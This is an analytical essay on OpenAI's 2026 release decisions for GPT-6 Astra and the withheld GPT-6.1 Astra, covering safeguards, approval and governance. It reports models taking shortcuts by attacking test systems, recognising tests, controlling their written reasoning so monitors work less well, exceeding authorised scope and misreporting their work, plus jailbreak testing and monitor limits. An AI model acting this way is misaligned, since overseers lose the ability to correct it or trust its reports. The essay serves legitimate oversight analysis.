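OpenAI resumed its largest paused training run, for future versions of Astra, on 28 August. It released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. Organisations in Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity defenders, got the model first, and paying customers and developers got it over the next few days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

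The public got only some of the capabilities that the specialists had tested. When OpenAI asked for working demonstrations of software attacks, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks, while Daybreak Blue, the version for vetted defenders, completed 92%. Both versions use the same underlying model, so the case for release depended on the safeguards separating them.

The evidence on those safeguards was mostly encouraging. Four private companies tried to jailbreak Astra, with more information about its defences than an ordinary attacker would have, and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks, and the company added countermeasures.

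OpenAI also had to consider harm the model might do without a malicious user. After the Hugging Face break-in, it designed tests with very hard tasks and a tempting shortcut: attacking the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. Two days before the release, OpenAI reported that Sol tried to take a shortcut in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

A score of zero is impressive, but Astra may have recognised some of its tests. In a simulation based on coding work by OpenAI's staff, Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 8.8% of tasks, compared with 2.6% for Sol and 0.75% in the real work that the tasks came from. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in this simulation, but it is unclear how much of that improvement would carry over to real use.

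One result got clearly worse. OpenAI's monitors read a model's private reasoning for signs of trouble, and they work less well if the model can control what it writes there. OpenAI tested for this control by telling models how to write their reasoning, for example in alternating capital and small letters. For passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word), Astra obeyed 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, and it described sunlight crossing a wooden desk before giving the right answer.

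On the day of the release, outside specialists raised a related concern that Astra's design would make later AI agents harder to monitor (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*).

OpenAI's live monitor reads a model's actions as well as its reasoning, which makes the monitor harder to fool, and it can pause or end a conversation. But it runs while the model is working, so harm can happen before it reacts. With some kinds of connection, it can send an alert but can't stop the conversation automatically. Whoever approved Astra therefore accepted a model that seemed to behave better than Sol but would be harder to catch if it misbehaved.

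### Who approved Astra

The OpenAI system card describes the last steps only briefly. Based on an internal Safeguards Report, the Safety Advisory Group advised that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch, and "OpenAI leadership" agreed. Under the Preparedness Framework, "leadership" here means Sam Altman or someone he designated. OpenAI has not said which of them decided, or whether any member of the group disagreed, so there is no public sign that anyone was overruled.

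The role of the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, is even less clear. OpenAI's August statement, its announcement of 1 September and its safety overview do not mention the committee. Zico Kolter said in May that it holds a review meeting before each major release, so it probably reviewed Astra. There appears to be no public record of whether it asked for more evidence, requested a delay or simply heard a briefing.

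No government had to approve the release of GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the American review before launch was voluntary and came with a disclaimer that it was not a clearance, and that Europe had no check before release. Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, the UK AI Security Institute published worrying results from its own tests of Astra.

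### The dispute over the preparedness team

While OpenAI was still testing Astra, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people in charge of biological and cyber risks. Nobody seems to have lost a job, and the company described the change as a way to streamline before selling shares to the public.

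OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its story when Constantin added the denial.

The two sides agree that senior staff lead the work on each type of risk. They dispute whether a team still exists around those people, though this could be a disagreement about labels. An approver mainly needs to know whether anyone below Jain combines the separate assessments. Astra's release involved cyber misuse, biological misuse and the model's own unauthorised actions, and some of the same safeguards had to cover all three. If nobody on the technical staff combines the assessments, the Safety Advisory Group has to do it during its review, when a launch may be only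 days away.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed the cancellation the same day. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. These faults are more dangerous together, because a user can correct an agent that goes too far only if the agent accurately reports what it did.

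Jain also said that OpenAI had to find the right line "between staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness" (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). An agent that stops at every obstacle is of little use, but one that has learned to keep going may treat a missing permission as another obstacle. No test can determine how much of this persistence is acceptable.

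It is unclear who decided to stop the launch. Jain spoke for the company, but OpenAI does not appear to have said whether the decision was hers, Altman's, the Safety Advisory Group's or the board committee's. It is also not known whether anyone inside argued for going ahead. OpenAI had a commercial reason to launch, since its annual developer conference took place the next day.

The company planned to train better versions from the same base model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", whose title suggests a test of whether a model is honest about obstacles that stopped its work. Such dishonesty would be close to one of the faults in 6.1, so OpenAI was evidently still looking for it.

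If the new model passed such a test, that would be only part of the answer. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said of 6.1 that training a model to do better on the test that exposed a problem does not necessarily remove the cause, and that the improvement has to hold on other tests too. An approver could ask for the results of 6.1 and 6.2 side by side, on tests not used in training.

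### Whether a company should decide alone

Several critics praised the decision on 6.1 but objected to OpenAI being the one to make it. Jackson argued that no private company should decide whether its own potentially dangerous product reaches the public. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to secure its models and taken weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. It also had a financial interest in releasing the best model available, and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. Even if OpenAI continued to behave well, its competitors might not. Jackson wanted governments to be able to assess models and decide whether companies could release them.

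In comments to the Science Media Centre, Barez called for independent oversight and a way to find out how such decisions were made, while Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted enforceable government rules. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that people were debating the decision at all, since nobody, he said, would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the information released so far did not show how likely 6.1 was to cause harm.

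The argument for internal review is that it worked here. OpenAI's own tests found the faults, the results reached someone who could act on them, and the company gave up a launch, apparently without a legal order to do so. Jackson thought OpenAI deserved a fair bit of credit. He expected some people to dismiss the announcement as publicity, but pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

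The critics' main doubt is whether companies will make the same choice every time, and one good decision does little to settle that. OpenAI also gave up less by withholding 6.1 than it would have by withholding Astra, because customers could keep using Astra. A harder test would be whether a company withholds a model far better than anything else it sells when a rival launches something similar the same week.

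A government veto would not be enough by itself, either. The known evidence against 6.1 came from OpenAI's tests, so an official who could block the release would have needed those results or the means to produce similar ones. Withholding a model from the public also leaves it inside the company. Jain acknowledged this, saying OpenAI wanted development to be safe both internally and when it shipped a model to users.

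### What can be learned from three cases

| | GPT-4o update | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main evidence against release | Some testers felt that it was slightly off | Critical cyber ability, and reasoning that was harder to monitor | Worse results than its predecessor on two tests of behaviour |
| Who decided, according to OpenAI | "We" | "OpenAI leadership" | Apparently not stated |
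| Objections known to have lost | The expert testers' | None | None |
| Cost of waiting | Small, as the old version still worked | Large, as this was a major new model | Moderate, as Astra was already on sale |
| Result | Released, then withdrawn | Released with restrictions | Withheld |

In May 2025 OpenAI promised that deception could block a launch, and in September 2026 it withheld a model partly for deception. The promise may well have helped, but these cases are not clear evidence of improvement, because OpenAI had also just had a series of embarrassing incidents with its agents, which would have made any company more careful.

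The evidence also differed, since the testers of GPT-4o had only a feeling and the testers of 6.1 had scores. OpenAI has shown that it will act on bad scores, but not that it would now delay a launch because an experienced tester was uneasy and could not say why. Testers are likely to notice a new kind of danger first as this sort of unease, because nobody will have written a test for it yet.

The GPT-4o case shows that good metrics and happy users are not enough to justify a release, and the 6.1 case shows that a company can stop its own launch. But the three cases cannot show how often OpenAI gets these decisions right. The company released many other models in the same period, and these three are well known because something went wrong or because OpenAI chose to explain itself. The comparison also omits the two delays that Kolter's committee formally requested, since the public does not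 know which models they concerned. Nobody can check whether 6.1 would have done harm, and Anthropic or Google might handle the same evidence quite differently.

In all three cases, OpenAI has published a great deal about its models and tests, but apparently not the briefing that the approver read. This is the largest gap, because outsiders can judge whether the evidence supported each decision, but not whether the approver had seen or understood that evidence.
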